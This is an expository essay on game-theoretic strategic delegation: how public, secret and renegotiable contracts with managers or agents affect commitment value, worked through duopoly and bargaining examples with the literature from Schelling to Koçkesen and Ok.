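# How delegation contracts lose commitment value when others cannot see them clearly

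## Contracts with delegates as public commitments, up to 1987

Strategic delegation is the practice of letting someone else play a game on one's behalf because that person will play it differently. For example, an owner may leave output decisions to a manager, or an athlete may send an agent to salary talks. People often delegate for ordinary reasons, such as the agent's knowledge of the market. But a delegate with the right pay or orders can be worth hiring even without any special skill, because the other side knows whom it faces and gives way.

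The principal is the player whose interests are at stake, and the delegate is the person, firm or piece of software that plays in its place. The delegation contract consists of the payments or instructions that determine how the delegate will play. The original game is the game as the principals would play it themselves. A player's commitment value is the extra payoff it gets from being able to bind itself before the other side acts. Whether a delegate brings any commitment value depends heavily on what the other side can see of the contract. Economists' models up to 1987 assumed that the other side could see all of it, and later work challenged that assumption.

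### Games, equilibria and empty threats

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a best response if no other strategy would give the player a higher payoff, given what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which everyone is playing a best response. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes such an equilibrium as a complete prediction of the game.

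A pure strategy picks one action for certain, while a mixed strategy picks among actions with set probabilities, as a tax office does when it audits one return in fifty at random. A player who moves first and binds itself (the leader) can commit to either kind. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, point out that randomising doesn't help the leader if the player who responds (the follower) sees the actual draw before replying. If the follower knows only the odds, the leader can always do at least as well as in its best Nash equilibrium by committing to the odds it would have played there. Pure commitments don't guarantee this. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, whoever has to show a coin first loses.

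Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, show this with a small bargaining game. Player 1 makes a low or high offer, and player 2 accepts or refuses. If player 2 accepts a low offer, player 1 gets $5 and player 2 gets $1. An accepted high offer reverses the amounts, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 offers low and player 2 accepts. In another, player 1 offers high because player 2 plans to refuse a low offer. Neither player gains by deviating from the second equilibrium, because a low offer would earn player 1 nothing, and the plan to refuse doesn't reduce player 2's payoff as long as no low offer arrives. But if player 1 did offer low, player 2 would accept, since $1 is better than nothing.

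A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the players' strategies are best responses from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. This rules out threats that a player would not carry out. Only the low offer meets this condition, and player 2 gets just $1 because they have no way to commit to the threat.

### What moving first is worth

The standard example of commitment value comes from duopoly, a market with two sellers. Take two firms that make the same good at the same constant unit cost, and suppose that the price minus that unit cost equals 12 minus total output. If firm 1 makes q₁ units and firm 2 makes q₂, the margin on every unit is 12 − q₁ − q₂, and firm 1 earns

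π₁ = q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂).

This profit peaks where 12 − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0, so firm 1's best response is q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. Firm 1 wants to make half a unit less for every extra unit it expects from firm 2. Firm 2's best response has the same form.

If neither firm sees the other's choice before making its own, then in equilibrium each firm's output is the best response to the other's. By symmetry q = (12 − q)/2, so each firm produces 4 units. The margin is 12 − 8 = 4, and each firm earns 16. This is the Cournot outcome, named after the French mathematician who analysed such markets in 1838.

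Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist, later used the same market to argue that a firm gains if it can commit to its quantity. If firm 1 publicly fixes q₁ first, firm 2 replies with (12 − q₁)/2. The margin is then also (12 − q₁)/2, so firm 1 earns q₁(12 − q₁)/2, which is largest at q₁ = 6. Firm 2 produces 3, the margin is 3, and the profits are 18 for firm 1 and 9 for firm 2. This is the Stackelberg outcome, and firm 1's commitment value is 18 − 16 = 2.

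Six units is not firm 1's best response to three. Once firm 2 has settled on 3, firm 1 would rather make 4.5 and earn 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. If firm 1 has only announced 6 and can still change its mind, it will be tempted to cut back. A rival that foresees this has no reason to stop at 3, so firm 1 gains from leading only if it cannot reduce its output later.

### Schelling's two conditions

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1956) worked out what a player needs to get into that position. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows the $20,000 figure, so bluffing is useless. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. He would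 now really refuse to go above $16,000, so the seller can only accept that offer or reject it.

The bet has to be irreversible, and the seller has to know about it. Schelling says that if the seller doesn't know, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. Even a reliable commitment can go wrong if communication is slow. If both sides bargain by letter and each letter binds its writer when signed, the buyer may sign for $16,000 while the seller's letter, firm at $19,000, is already in the post, and no sale takes place.

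The bet is harder to make irreversible than the example suggests. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel it and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party collects nothing if the house sells at $16,000, so it gains by accepting even a small sum, and bargaining over the house then starts again. Schelling thought most contractual commitments similarly move the negotiation to someone who may be harder to reach or less inclined to concede, and hold only to the extent that this person is. He imagined specialist firms whose business would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

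The penalty must also be large enough. With a forfeit of only $500, the buyer would still rather pay $19,000 than lose the house, and the seller would hold out for that price. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the 1960 book that includes the earlier essay, Schelling (1980) treats any commitment as a penalty that a player attaches to every course of action but one. If the penalty is smaller than the gain from breaking the commitment, the player has only imposed a loss on himself.

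A bargaining agent can meet these conditions in two ways. One is to carry orders that nobody can change. If a board of directors has authorised its agent to pay at most $16,000, and the board cannot meet again for months, the agent has a firm position as soon as the seller learns these facts. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, describe such an agent as a device that commits the player to a strategy.

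The other way is to send someone who wants different things. An insurance company can threaten to take a car accident to court more convincingly than the driver can, since it has a reputation to protect in later claims. Another of Schelling's examples is an extortionist who employs sadists to collect. He also models the idea as a game. Column chooses I or II, and Row sees the choice before choosing i or ii. A third person, who at first has no say, receives a by-product of the outcome.

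| | Column plays I | Column plays II |
|---|---|---|
| Answer i | Row 5, Column 3, third person 2 | Row 0, Column 2, third person 1 |
| Answer ii | Row 0, Column 4, third person 1 | Row 1, Column 5, third person 0 |

If Row plays for himself, he answers I with i and II with ii. Column then gets 3 from I and 5 from II, so Column plays II and Row gets 1. If Row instead hands his move irrevocably to the third person, who prefers i whatever Column does, Column gets 3 from I and only 2 from II. Column therefore switches to I, and Row's payoff rises to 5. Even if Row has to fund the third person's payoff of 2 himself, he keeps 3.

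### A manager's pay as the commitment

The third person in that game happens to have preferences that suit the principal, but a contract lets a principal create such preferences in an agent. In Koçkesen and Ok's bargaining game, player 2 can hire an agent who is paid only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. If player 1 can read the contract, player 1 makes a high offer, and player 2 gets $5 minus the agent's cost. Hiring is worthwhile if the agent costs less than the $4 at stake.

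In the 1980s economists applied this idea to the theory of the firm. Managers often seemed to pursue sales at the expense of profit, and economists had explained this by managers' own motives and the difficulty owners have in controlling them. John Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm*, Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, offered another explanation. Owners who care only about profit may deliberately pay their managers to care about something else, because doing so changes how rival firms behave.

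In the models, owners first set their managers' incentives, which everyone sees, and the managers then compete. To find the subgame-perfect equilibrium, one works backwards from what the managers will do under each pair of contracts to the contracts the owners will therefore choose.

Suppose a manager receives a fixed salary plus a share of a performance score, which is the firm's profit plus a bonus of b for every unit sold. The manager chooses output to maximise this score. The salary and the share do not affect that choice, so whatever the bonus, the owner can adjust them until total pay matches what the manager could earn elsewhere. Pay is therefore the same in every case, and the profits below are before pay. Vickers attached the extra reward to sales volume, and Fershtman and Judd attached it to revenue. With a constant unit cost c, the two have much the same effect, because a score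 with weight α on profit and 1 − α on revenue equals profit plus (1 − α)c per unit sold.

Return to the duopoly, and let only owner 1 hire a manager on such terms. The manager maximises

q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂) + bq₁,

which gives the best response q₁ = (12 + b − q₂)/2. At any given rival output the manager makes b/2 units more than the owner would. Owner 2 still runs firm 2 for profit, with q₂ = (12 − q₁)/2. Solving the two equations together gives

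q₁ = 4 + 2b/3 and q₂ = 4 − b/3.

Total output is 8 + b/3, so the margin is 4 − b/3. Owner 1's profit is then

(4 + 2b/3)(4 − b/3) = 16 + 4b/3 − 2b²/9.

The slope of this expression in b is 4/3 − 4b/9, which reaches zero at b = 3. With a bonus of 3, firm 1 makes 6 units and firm 2 makes 3. The margin is 3 per unit, so firm 1 earns a profit of 18 and firm 2 earns 9.

These are exactly the Stackelberg numbers, although the two firms chose their outputs at the same time. The contract came first, and it removed the leader's incentive to cut back. If the rival produces 3, a profit-maximising owner would produce less than 6, but a manager with a bonus of 3 would choose 6, since (12 + 3 − 3)/2 = 6. As Fanti, Gori and Sodini sum up the early models in *Managerial delegation theory revisited*, an owner who is alone in delegating becomes a Stackelberg leader.

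Owner 2 can do the same sum. With bonuses b₁ and b₂ the managers' best responses are q₁ = (12 + b₁ − q₂)/2 and q₂ = (12 + b₂ − q₁)/2, and together they give

q₁ = (12 + 2b₁ − b₂)/3 and q₂ = (12 + 2b₂ − b₁)/3.

The margin is (12 − b₁ − b₂)/3, so owner 1 earns

(12 + 2b₁ − b₂)(12 − b₁ − b₂)/9.

Setting the slope in b₁ to zero gives 12 − 4b₁ − b₂ = 0, or b₁ = 3 − b₂/4. An owner therefore wants a slightly less aggressive manager when the rival is more aggressive. Owner 2's condition is symmetric, so in equilibrium b = 3 − b/4, which gives b = 2.4. Each firm makes (12 + 2.4)/3 = 4.8 units. The margin falls to 12 − 9.6 = 2.4, and each owner earns 4.8 × 2.4 = 11.52.

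The table gives the owners' profits if they first decide publicly whether to delegate and then set the best bonuses for that situation. Owner 1's profit comes first.

| | Owner 2 keeps control | Owner 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 keeps control | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| Owner 1 delegates | 18, 9 | 11.52, 11.52 |

An owner earns more by delegating, both when the other owner doesn't delegate (18 against 16) and when the other owner does (11.52 against 9). But when both delegate, each earns 11.52 instead of the 16 they would earn if neither did, so the choice is a prisoners' dilemma. Buyers benefit because total output rises from 8 to 9.6. According to Fanti and colleagues, contracts that reward a manager for beating the rival's profit, or for market share, lead owners into the same dilemma. However, in *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) later studied how public contracts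 can support cooperation.

So when firms compete in quantities, a firm gains from commitment only if its rival does not commit, even when contracts are perfectly visible. Fershtman and Judd found that the bonus changes sign when firms sell differentiated goods and compete in prices, so owners reward managers at less than the marginal profit on a sale. These managers keep prices high, and a rival's best reply is to raise its own price, which benefits both firms. Sklivas likewise found that delegation brings quantity competition closer to perfect competition and price competition closer to collusion. In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners depart less from plain profit incentives when they are unsure about costs at the time of contracting, and more when the two firms' costs tend to move together.

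Owner 1 gains in the one-sided case only because owner 2 makes 3 units instead of 4, and owner 2 makes that cut only because he knows about the contract in the other firm. If he didn't know about the bonus and still made 4, firm 1's manager would make (12 + 3 − 4)/2 = 5.5 units, the margin would be 2.5, and owner 1 would earn 13.75. This is less than the 16 he could have earned without a manager, and the problem is the same as with the house buyer's secret bet.

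Owner 2 must also be confident that the contract it has read will stay in force. Once owner 2 has settled on 3 units, owner 1 would gain by secretly scrapping the bonus and making 4.5 units.

The models of 1985 to 1987 assume that the rival knows the contract and knows that it will stand. These are strong assumptions about a pay agreement between two private parties. Britain and the United States were the first to require companies to disclose managers' contracts, and did so only in the early 1990s. Fanti and colleagues note that the main purpose of the rules was to protect shareholders. Koçkesen and Ok observe that outsiders cannot see the contracts behind most real transactions, a point Michael Katz turned into a formal objection in 1991.

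## Secret contracts and their exceptions, 1991 to 2007

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that a contract generally can't commit the principal if outsiders can't read it. Under two conditions, a game between delegates with secret contracts has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as the original game. Later work studied cases this result doesn't cover, mainly games in which one player moves after seeing what the other has done.

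### The duopoly with sealed contracts

In the earlier example of two firms whose margin is 12 minus total output, a public bonus of 3 per unit raised owner 1's profit to 18. Suppose owner 1 instead keeps the contract secret, so that firm 2 knows firm 1 has a manager but can't read the terms. If firm 2 still expects firm 1 to make 6 units and therefore makes 3, owner 1 does better to leave out the bonus. The manager then makes 4.5 units and the owner earns 20.25.

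The temptation is there whatever firm 2 makes. Write M for 12 − q₂. A manager with a bonus of b makes (M + b)/2 units, which leaves a margin of (M − b)/2, so the owner earns

(M + b)(M − b)/4 = (M² − b²)/4.

A secret bonus therefore costs the owner b²/4 and brings in nothing. For a bonus of 3, the cost is 2.25, the difference between 20.25 and 18. A public bonus distorts output in the same way, but it also makes firm 2 cut its own output by b/3, which is why the owner pays it. As Polo and Tedeschi explain more generally in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, a rival who can't see a change in the contract can't react to it, so the principal weighs the change with the rival's action held fixed.

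Firm 2 can work this out as well, so it won't expect 6. Suppose it expects 4.5. It then makes 3.75, and owner 1 would want to make 4.125 in response. If firm 2 expects 4.125, owner 1 would want about 4.03. Each round shrinks the gap between this output and 4 by three quarters. Firm 2's expectation matches what owner 1 wants only when each firm makes 4 units. Both owners then earn 16, and the commitment value falls from 2 to zero.

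Secrecy can benefit the owners. When both could hire managers publicly, each paid a bonus of 2.4 and earned 11.52. With secret contracts, either owner could earn 12.96 by dropping the bonus while the rival still produced 4.8 units, so both dropped it and each earned 16. Secrecy thus frees the owners from a prisoners' dilemma, but buyers lose the extra output. Where firms compete in prices, secrecy hurts the owners, because contracts that rivals cannot see no longer keep both prices high.

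### Why the result holds more widely

The argument doesn't depend on the numbers. Koçkesen and Ok explain that the outside party can't make its strategy depend on a contract it doesn't see, so it has one plan for all possible contracts. The principal will choose terms that make the delegate respond to that plan in the principal's best interest. The outside party expects this and makes its own best response to the delegate's play. Both sides are then playing best responses under the original payoffs, which is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, if the principals start from a Nash equilibrium and give their delegates matching interests, neither can gain by secretly changing the terms.

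All this requires a contract that gets the delegate to play as the principal would wish, at no extra cost. Such a contract exists if Katz's two conditions hold. The first is that some contract "solves" the usual agency problems, such as getting a delegate to work hard when nobody is watching. The second is that principal and delegate have the same preferences over income and effort. Both conditions must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, knows that the others know it, and so on. For example, under a lease, a manager who pays the owner a fixed fee and keeps all the profit has every reason to run the firm as the owner would, if he doesn't mind the risk.

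If a simultaneous game has only one Nash equilibrium, a secret contract cannot lead the players to any other outcome. Koçkesen and Ok say that this creates severe difficulties for the managerial models of Vickers, Fershtman and Judd, and Sklivas, since all of them are games of this kind. Katz's result is weaker if the original game has several Nash equilibria. Delegates still cannot produce an outcome that was not already an equilibrium outcome, but the result does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

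### Terms that bind by accident

Katz wrote that his conditions typically fail, and that terms written only to motivate a delegate or to share risk may then commit the principal as a side effect.

In the duopoly, suppose that firm 1's manager has to do selling work that the owner can't observe, that pay can depend only on profit and sales, and that the manager won't do the work for a commission of less than 3 per unit. Without that work, the firm loses a fixed sum of 4. Owner 1 keeps the commission because dropping it in secret would save the 2.25 it costs in distorted output but lose the 4. Firm 2 doesn't need to read the contract, because anyone familiar with the trade knows that managers earn a commission of 3. It expects firm 1 to produce 6 units and produces 3 itself, and owner 1 earns 18. This is the Stackelberg outcome again, although owner 1 didn't write the contract with firm 2 in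 mind.

The agency problem limits the size of such a commitment. If owner 1 wanted a bonus of 5 for its effect on the rival, firm 2 would expect him to cut it secretly to 3. The commitment can also hurt the owner. In price competition, owners want managers who keep prices up, but a commission on sales pushes managers to cut them. The exception probably covers many more real contracts than the rule, because few delegates have exactly their principal's attitude to work and risk. But it doesn't apply to the models of 1985 to 1987, in which the bonus had no purpose except its effect on the rival.

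### Threats that a delegate would carry out

The other large gap in Katz's result concerns games with successive moves, which often have Nash equilibria that rest on empty threats. A secret contract can't move the players outside the Nash outcomes, but it might move them from the subgame-perfect outcome to another Nash outcome if the delegate would actually carry out the threat.

Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, found that delegation can be a useful commitment even when the other side cannot observe it and the players are free to play for themselves. How much it helps depends on the type of delegation, whether the game may repeat, and the chance that the other side will observe the delegation.

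By type they meant whether a contract gives the delegate incentives or instructions. In incentive delegation, the delegate decides what to do and is paid according to the result. In instructive delegation, the principal hands over a strategy that the delegate must follow, like Schelling's agent whose board cannot meet again for months. Instructions settle the reply to every move directly, whereas pay has to make the delegate want to carry out the threat when the time comes. But a principal can usually see how a game ended and pay accordingly, while checking that the delegate followed a whole strategy is harder. Koçkesen and Ok point out that it isn't clear how the principal could observe the probabilities in a mixed strategy. They therefore study contracts that depend only on the outcome.

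The example is the bargaining game from the previous section. A low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, a high offer reverses the amounts, and a refusal leaves both with nothing.

Suppose the responder can hire a delegate under one of two contracts. The tough contract pays the delegate only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. The weak contract pays for accepting either offer. The responder must pay the delegate at least what other work would pay, and must also pay to draw up the contract. Suppose these costs total $1. The proposer sees whether the responder has hired a delegate, but not which contract the delegate holds. In Katz's model, by contrast, the principal always uses a delegate, so the use of one carries no information.

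The responder's payoffs, after costs, are as follows.

| | Proposer offers low | Proposer offers high |
|---|---|---|
| Responder plays in person | 1 | 5 |
| Weak contract | 0 | 4 |
| Tough contract | −1 | 4 |

A proposer who faces a delegate has to guess whether the delegate's contract is tough or weak. A high offer brings the proposer $1, because both kinds of delegate accept it. A low offer brings $5 from a weak delegate and nothing from a tough one. If the proposer thinks the contract is tough with probability t, a low offer is worth 5(1 − t) dollars on average. The high offer is at least as good when 5(1 − t) ≤ 1, which means t ≥ 4/5.

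### Two kinds of equilibrium

Koçkesen and Ok look for sequential equilibria, which extend subgame perfection to games in which players can't see everything that has happened. Each player must do what is best given their beliefs about what they can't see, and these beliefs must be consistent with the strategies. The game has two kinds of sequential equilibrium.

In one kind of equilibrium, the responder hires a delegate, the contract is tough with probability at least 4/5, and the proposer makes a high offer. The responder gets $4 instead of $1. The proposer has no reason to make a low offer, because the delegate would probably refuse it. The responder gains nothing by changing the terms, because both contracts yield $4 against a high offer.

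In the other kind, the responder plays in person and gets $1. If a delegate appeared, the proposer would put the probability that the contract is weak at 1/5 or more, and would make a low offer with probability at least 3/4. Hiring is then unattractive, because even a weak contract would earn the responder at most a quarter of $4. More generally, when hiring costs k in total, the proposer must make the low offer with probability at least 1 − k/4.

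So a contract that nobody else can read may raise the responder's payoff from $1 to $4, or may never be made, depending on what the proposer believes when meeting a delegate.

Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008) explain in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* that, under a secret contract, a delegate may act against the principal's interest only at points that play never reaches. If play did reach such a point, the principal and delegate could share a larger total by agreeing on different terms in advance. The tough delegate's refusal of low offers meets this condition because no low offer arrives. The manager's 6 units in the simultaneous duopoly do not meet it, because he has to produce them and the owner loses money on them whenever firm 2's output is fixed.

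In a second example from the same paper, the first player chooses left or right, and the second player sees that choice before making their own. If both go left, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1. These payoffs are reversed if both go right, and both players get nothing if they don't match. A second player acting in person would always match, so the first player would go left. If the second player instead appoints a delegate who always goes right, the first player goes right too. This is the only equilibrium outcome when the contract is public, but when it is secret, both players going left is also possible.

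A player can commit by contract without leaving the game to a delegate. In *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, Gerratana and Koçkesen consider a firm deciding whether to enter a market. Entry earns the firm 2 if the incumbent accommodates it and loses it 1 if the incumbent fights. The incumbent would rather accommodate, whether its own costs are high or low. But it can promise an outside party an extra payment if it accommodates, equal to the larger of its gains from accommodating in the two cases. The incumbent then has nothing to gain by accommodating, and can deter entry even if the entrant cannot see the promise.

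This looks like the case of Schelling's buyer, whose bet was useless unless the seller knew of it. But here, an entrant that is already convinced such a promise exists stays out, and the incumbent never has to fight. A secret promise can't create that belief, and theory allows for the belief without explaining where it would come from.

### What the act of hiring tells the other side

Koçkesen and Ok argue that in their game the proposer has a reason to believe that a delegate's contract is probably tough. The proposer can see whether the responder has hired a delegate, and hiring one costs $1. A responder who expected a low offer would not hire, since playing in person would bring $1 and hiring would bring nothing. Hiring makes sense only for a responder who expects a high offer, and the proposer would make a high offer only if the contract were probably tough. This reasoning conflicts with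 the equilibrium without a delegate, which survives only because a proposer who did meet a delegate would think the contract might well be weak.

Game theorists call this kind of reasoning forward induction. A player treats an opponent's earlier choice as deliberate and asks what plan would make sense of it. In a standard example, player 1 chooses between taking 2 for certain and entering a game in which the players must coordinate on one of two outcomes. One outcome gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 a payoff of 1, and the other reverses these amounts. Player 1 would not give up 2 to get 1, so entering signals that player 1 is aiming for 3, and player 2 does best to coordinate on that outcome.

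The alternative is for the proposer to treat an unexpected delegate as a slip by the responder, in which case any belief about the contract is equally reasonable. Koçkesen and Ok instead use the idea of a "mistaken theory", which they take from the American economist David Kreps. The proposer concludes that they were wrong about which equilibrium was in force, and that the responder is presumably following another one in which responders do hire. Hiring someone takes time, effort and money, so Koçkesen and Ok find it hard to regard as a slip. This seems right for the appointment of a lawyer or a sports agent, but less so where delegation is easy, cheap and routine.

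They formalise the idea as a requirement they call well-supported equilibrium. Suppose a player sees something that should not have happened under the equilibrium in question. If it does happen in another sequential equilibrium, the player's beliefs and behaviour from that point on must match at least one such equilibrium. Otherwise, the requirement imposes no restriction.

To apply the new requirement to the bargaining game, one needs to know how proposers behave in equilibria where responders hire delegates. Suppose a proposer sometimes made low offers to delegates. The table shows that the weak contract would then earn more than the tough one, so every responder who hired would choose the weak contract. The proposer would expect this and always offer low, so hiring would no longer be worthwhile. Therefore, in every equilibrium where responders hire, the proposer always makes high offers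 to delegates. Under the new requirement, a proposer who is surprised by a delegate must also offer high. A responder who plays in person for $1 could then hire a delegate and get $4 instead, so the equilibrium without a delegate fails.

Koçkesen and Ok prove two general results of this kind for finite games in which the players move in turn and see each other's moves. Both assume that only one side can hire and that the cost of hiring is low enough. In the first result, the delegating player can receive any Nash equilibrium payoff of the original game that is at least the subgame-perfect payoff, as long as the outside party's own strategy contains no empty threats. The second result adds the well-supported requirement. If one of these Nash equilibria would pay the player more than the subgame-perfect equilibrium does, the player hires for certain and gains by doing so. Otherwise the player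 never hires.

They apply this to markets in which one firm chooses its output first and the other sees it. The follower generally hires a manager for strategic reasons, but the leader doesn't. In the duopoly's Stackelberg outcome, the follower earns only 9. Suppose the follower secretly hires a manager. The contract pays the manager for making 4 units if the leader makes 4. If the leader makes any other amount, the contract pays only for making enough to drive the margin to zero. If the leader believes the manager has this contract, its best choice is 4 units, and both firms earn 16. The follower gains 7 before paying for the manager.

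The follower has no reason to rewrite this contract in secret, unlike the bonus in the simultaneous game. When the leader produces 4 units, the follower's best response is also 4, so the manager does what the owner would want. Carrying out the threat to flood the market would hurt the owner, but the leader never triggers it.

The follower could demand even more. With a similar threat, it could limit the leader to 1 unit, produce 5.5 units itself and earn 30.25, and the leader would still prefer earning 5.5 to earning nothing. The general results show that the follower hires a manager and gains from doing so, but they don't show which of these outcomes the leader should expect. This is a serious gap because the leader can't read the contract and has to infer from the mere presence of a manager both that a threat exists and exactly which output would avoid it.

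### Reasons for doubt

Whether a visible hire shows that the contract is tough depends on how the proposer reasons, and Koçkesen and Ok acknowledge that other standards of reasoning give different results. Under one such standard, the proposer never expects anyone to choose a weakly dominated strategy, meaning one that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. In the table, the weak contract weakly dominates the tough one because it earns as much against a high offer and $1 more against a low offer. A proposer who reasons this way rules out the tough contract and makes a low offer to every delegate, so the responder has no reason to hire one. Koçkesen and Ok confirm that their hiring equilibria do not survive when one removes weakly dominated strategies step by step. For the same reason, these equilibria fail strategic stability, a demanding test that other theorists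 had proposed in 1986.

They also report that the objection disappears if there is any chance, however small, that the proposer sees the contract. When the proposer does see it, a tough contract brings a high offer and $4, while a weak one brings a low offer and nothing, so the weak contract is no longer always at least as good. In the equilibrium with hiring, the responder now strictly prefers the tough contract, because it earns more if the proposer sees it and no less if the proposer doesn't.

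If a leak is likely enough, the argument about what hiring reveals is unnecessary. Suppose the proposer sees the contract with probability p and makes a low offer to any delegate whose contract stays hidden. A responder who hires a tough delegate gets $4 with probability p and −$1 otherwise, an average of 5p − 1 dollars. This is more than the $1 from playing in person if p is above 2/5, so the equilibrium without a delegate then fails whatever the proposer believes about hidden contracts. This fits Fershtman and Kalai's finding that the probability of being observed matters. Their other factor, repetition, may work in a similar way, since proposers who hear of a delegate's earlier refusals learn something about the contract's terms.

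The choice among tests of this kind is partly a matter of taste. Eric van Damme's version of forward induction supports hiring in the bargaining game only if the players use pure strategies. It treats an unexpected move as a clear signal only when exactly one continuation would make the move profitable, and there are several with mixed strategies. A stronger test by Nabil Al-Najjar gives the result that Koçkesen and Ok want, but can also rule out equilibria that seem reasonable. Koçkesen and Ok place their own test between the two and don't claim it is better in general. They agree with Kreps that the right refinement may depend on features of a situation that the formal model omits.

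One such feature is the reason people hire delegates. The responder in the bargaining game has no outside earnings, and Koçkesen and Ok note that if the responder could earn enough elsewhere in the meantime, delegation would happen for non-strategic reasons. Suppose that sending a delegate frees the responder to earn $2. A weak contract followed by a low offer then leaves the responder with $2 in all, which is better than the $1 from staying. There is therefore an equilibrium in which responders hire weak delegates and proposers offer them little. The well-supported requirement no longer excludes this equilibrium, because a proposer who meets a delegate can explain the hiring by the outside earnings. Much real delegation also happens for non-strategic reasons. For example, a client who hires a lawyer mainly for the lawyer's knowledge of the law doesn't reveal much about the lawyer's instructions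 on settlement.

The evidence on how people reason isn't encouraging either. Russell Cooper and colleagues tested the game with the sure payoff of 2 in the laboratory, and according to Koçkesen and Ok, the results gave mixed support to forward induction. Fershtman and Gneezy's *Strategic Delegation* (2001), an experiment on hidden delegates, found that proposers expected the responder's delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer, which is the opposite of what the theory requires.

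The model also assumes that nobody can rewrite the contract once the proposer has moved. If a low offer arrived, the responder and the delegate would both gain by replacing the tough contract and accepting the offer.

In more recent work, the responder can gain from uncertainty about the delegate's preferences without threatening to refuse good deals. Konrad and Thum (2020), in *Equilibrium opacity in ultimatum‐offer bargaining*, let a buyer send a delegate whose willingness to pay is random, with two equally distant values above and below the buyer's own. Suppose a good is worth 10 to the buyer and costs the seller nothing. A seller who knows this and makes a final offer asks for 10. If the buyer's delegate will pay either 8 or 12, with equal odds, the seller can ask for 8 and sell for certain, or ask for 12 and sell half the time, for an average of 6. The seller asks for 8, and the buyer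 gains 2. The seller must still know the spread of the delegate's possible values, even though the actual value stays hidden. In many of the equilibria Konrad and Thum find, the buyer gains and no sale falls through. Lamprecht and Thum (2023), in *Opacity in bargaining over public good provision*, find that the responder still benefits when both sides send such delegates, although the parties provide too little of the public good they are bargaining over.

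### When both sides can sign secret contracts

In the models so far, only one player could hire an agent. Koçkesen (2007), in *Unobservable Contracts as Precommitments*, extended the analysis to games with successive moves in which both players can sign secret contracts. Koçkesen showed that such contracts can support any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game in which each player receives more than their individually rational payoff, which is the payoff they can secure whatever the other player does. Some of these outcomes are better for both players than the subgame-perfect outcome, so secret contracts can help players cooperate as well as gain at each other's expense.

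A small investment game shows how a threat can benefit both sides. An investor can put money into a business or stay out, in which case both sides get 1. If the investor puts money in, the business can share the proceeds, which gives each side 3, or keep them. If it keeps them, the investor can do nothing, which leaves the investor with 0 and the business with 5, or sue, which leaves the investor with −1 and the business with 0. An investor who handles disputes personally would lose by suing and so wouldn't sue. The business would therefore keep the proceeds, so the investor stays out. If the investor instead leaves disputes to a lawyer who earns a fee only by suing, and the business knows this, the business shares and both sides get 3 without a lawsuit.

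When both players can hire a delegate, it is harder to predict who will. According to Koçkesen and Ok, the bargaining game then has an equilibrium in which both players randomise between hiring and playing in person, even though the proposer would have no reason to hire if the other player could not. The well-supported requirement also guarantees less, ensuring only that at least one side hires, and only in games where some player could gain from an empty threat and no equilibrium involves a player randomising over whether to hire.

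Public contracts can still support many more outcomes than secret ones. Polo and Tedeschi prove that, with a rich enough choice of public contracts, any individually rational outcome can be an equilibrium, even one that is not a Nash outcome of the original game. The bonus contracts of the 1980s led to a single outcome only because they were so simple. A bonus makes a manager produce more or less at every level of rival output, but it can't change how strongly he responds to the rival. If his pay also depends on the rival's profit, the owner can change that response too, and can even make him expand when the rival expands. In the duopoly, these richer public contracts could support 3 units each, which maximizes the firms' joint profit and gives each owner 18. Under Katz's conditions, no secret contract, however elaborate, moves the firms from 4 units each.

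## Published contracts that can be secretly rewritten, 1988 to 2026

Publishing a contract answers Katz's objection only if the published terms stay in force. The principal and delegate can normally change them whenever both agree, and the other side may never find out. If changing the terms takes no money or effort and both know everything that matters, a published contract has no commitment value. From 1988 onward, economists looked for obstacles that would keep the two from agreeing on new terms.

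### Why the partners agree to a change

In the duopoly, owner 1 and the manager can share a gain of 2.25 by privately dropping the published bonus of 3 before production starts, just as they could if the contract were secret. Firm 2 expects this and ignores the published bonus, so each firm makes 4 units.

Renegotiation also undermines the secret threats of the previous section, even though the delegate never has to carry them out, because the partners can rewrite the contract after the other side has moved. In the bargaining game, if the proposer makes a low offer, the responder and a tough delegate would agree to accept it and share the dollar. The proposer foresees this and offers low. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) explain in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* that the argument is general. A contract can move players away from the subgame-perfect outcome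 only by making someone act against the partners' joint interest at some point in the game. If play reaches that point, the partners will change the contract. With free renegotiation, only subgame-perfect outcomes of the original game survive, whether or not the other side could read the first contract.

Irreversible decisions often create the temptation to rewrite a contract. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, give the example of a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. Once they have studied, everyone would be happier if she cancelled the test. But pupils who expect her to cancel it may not study.

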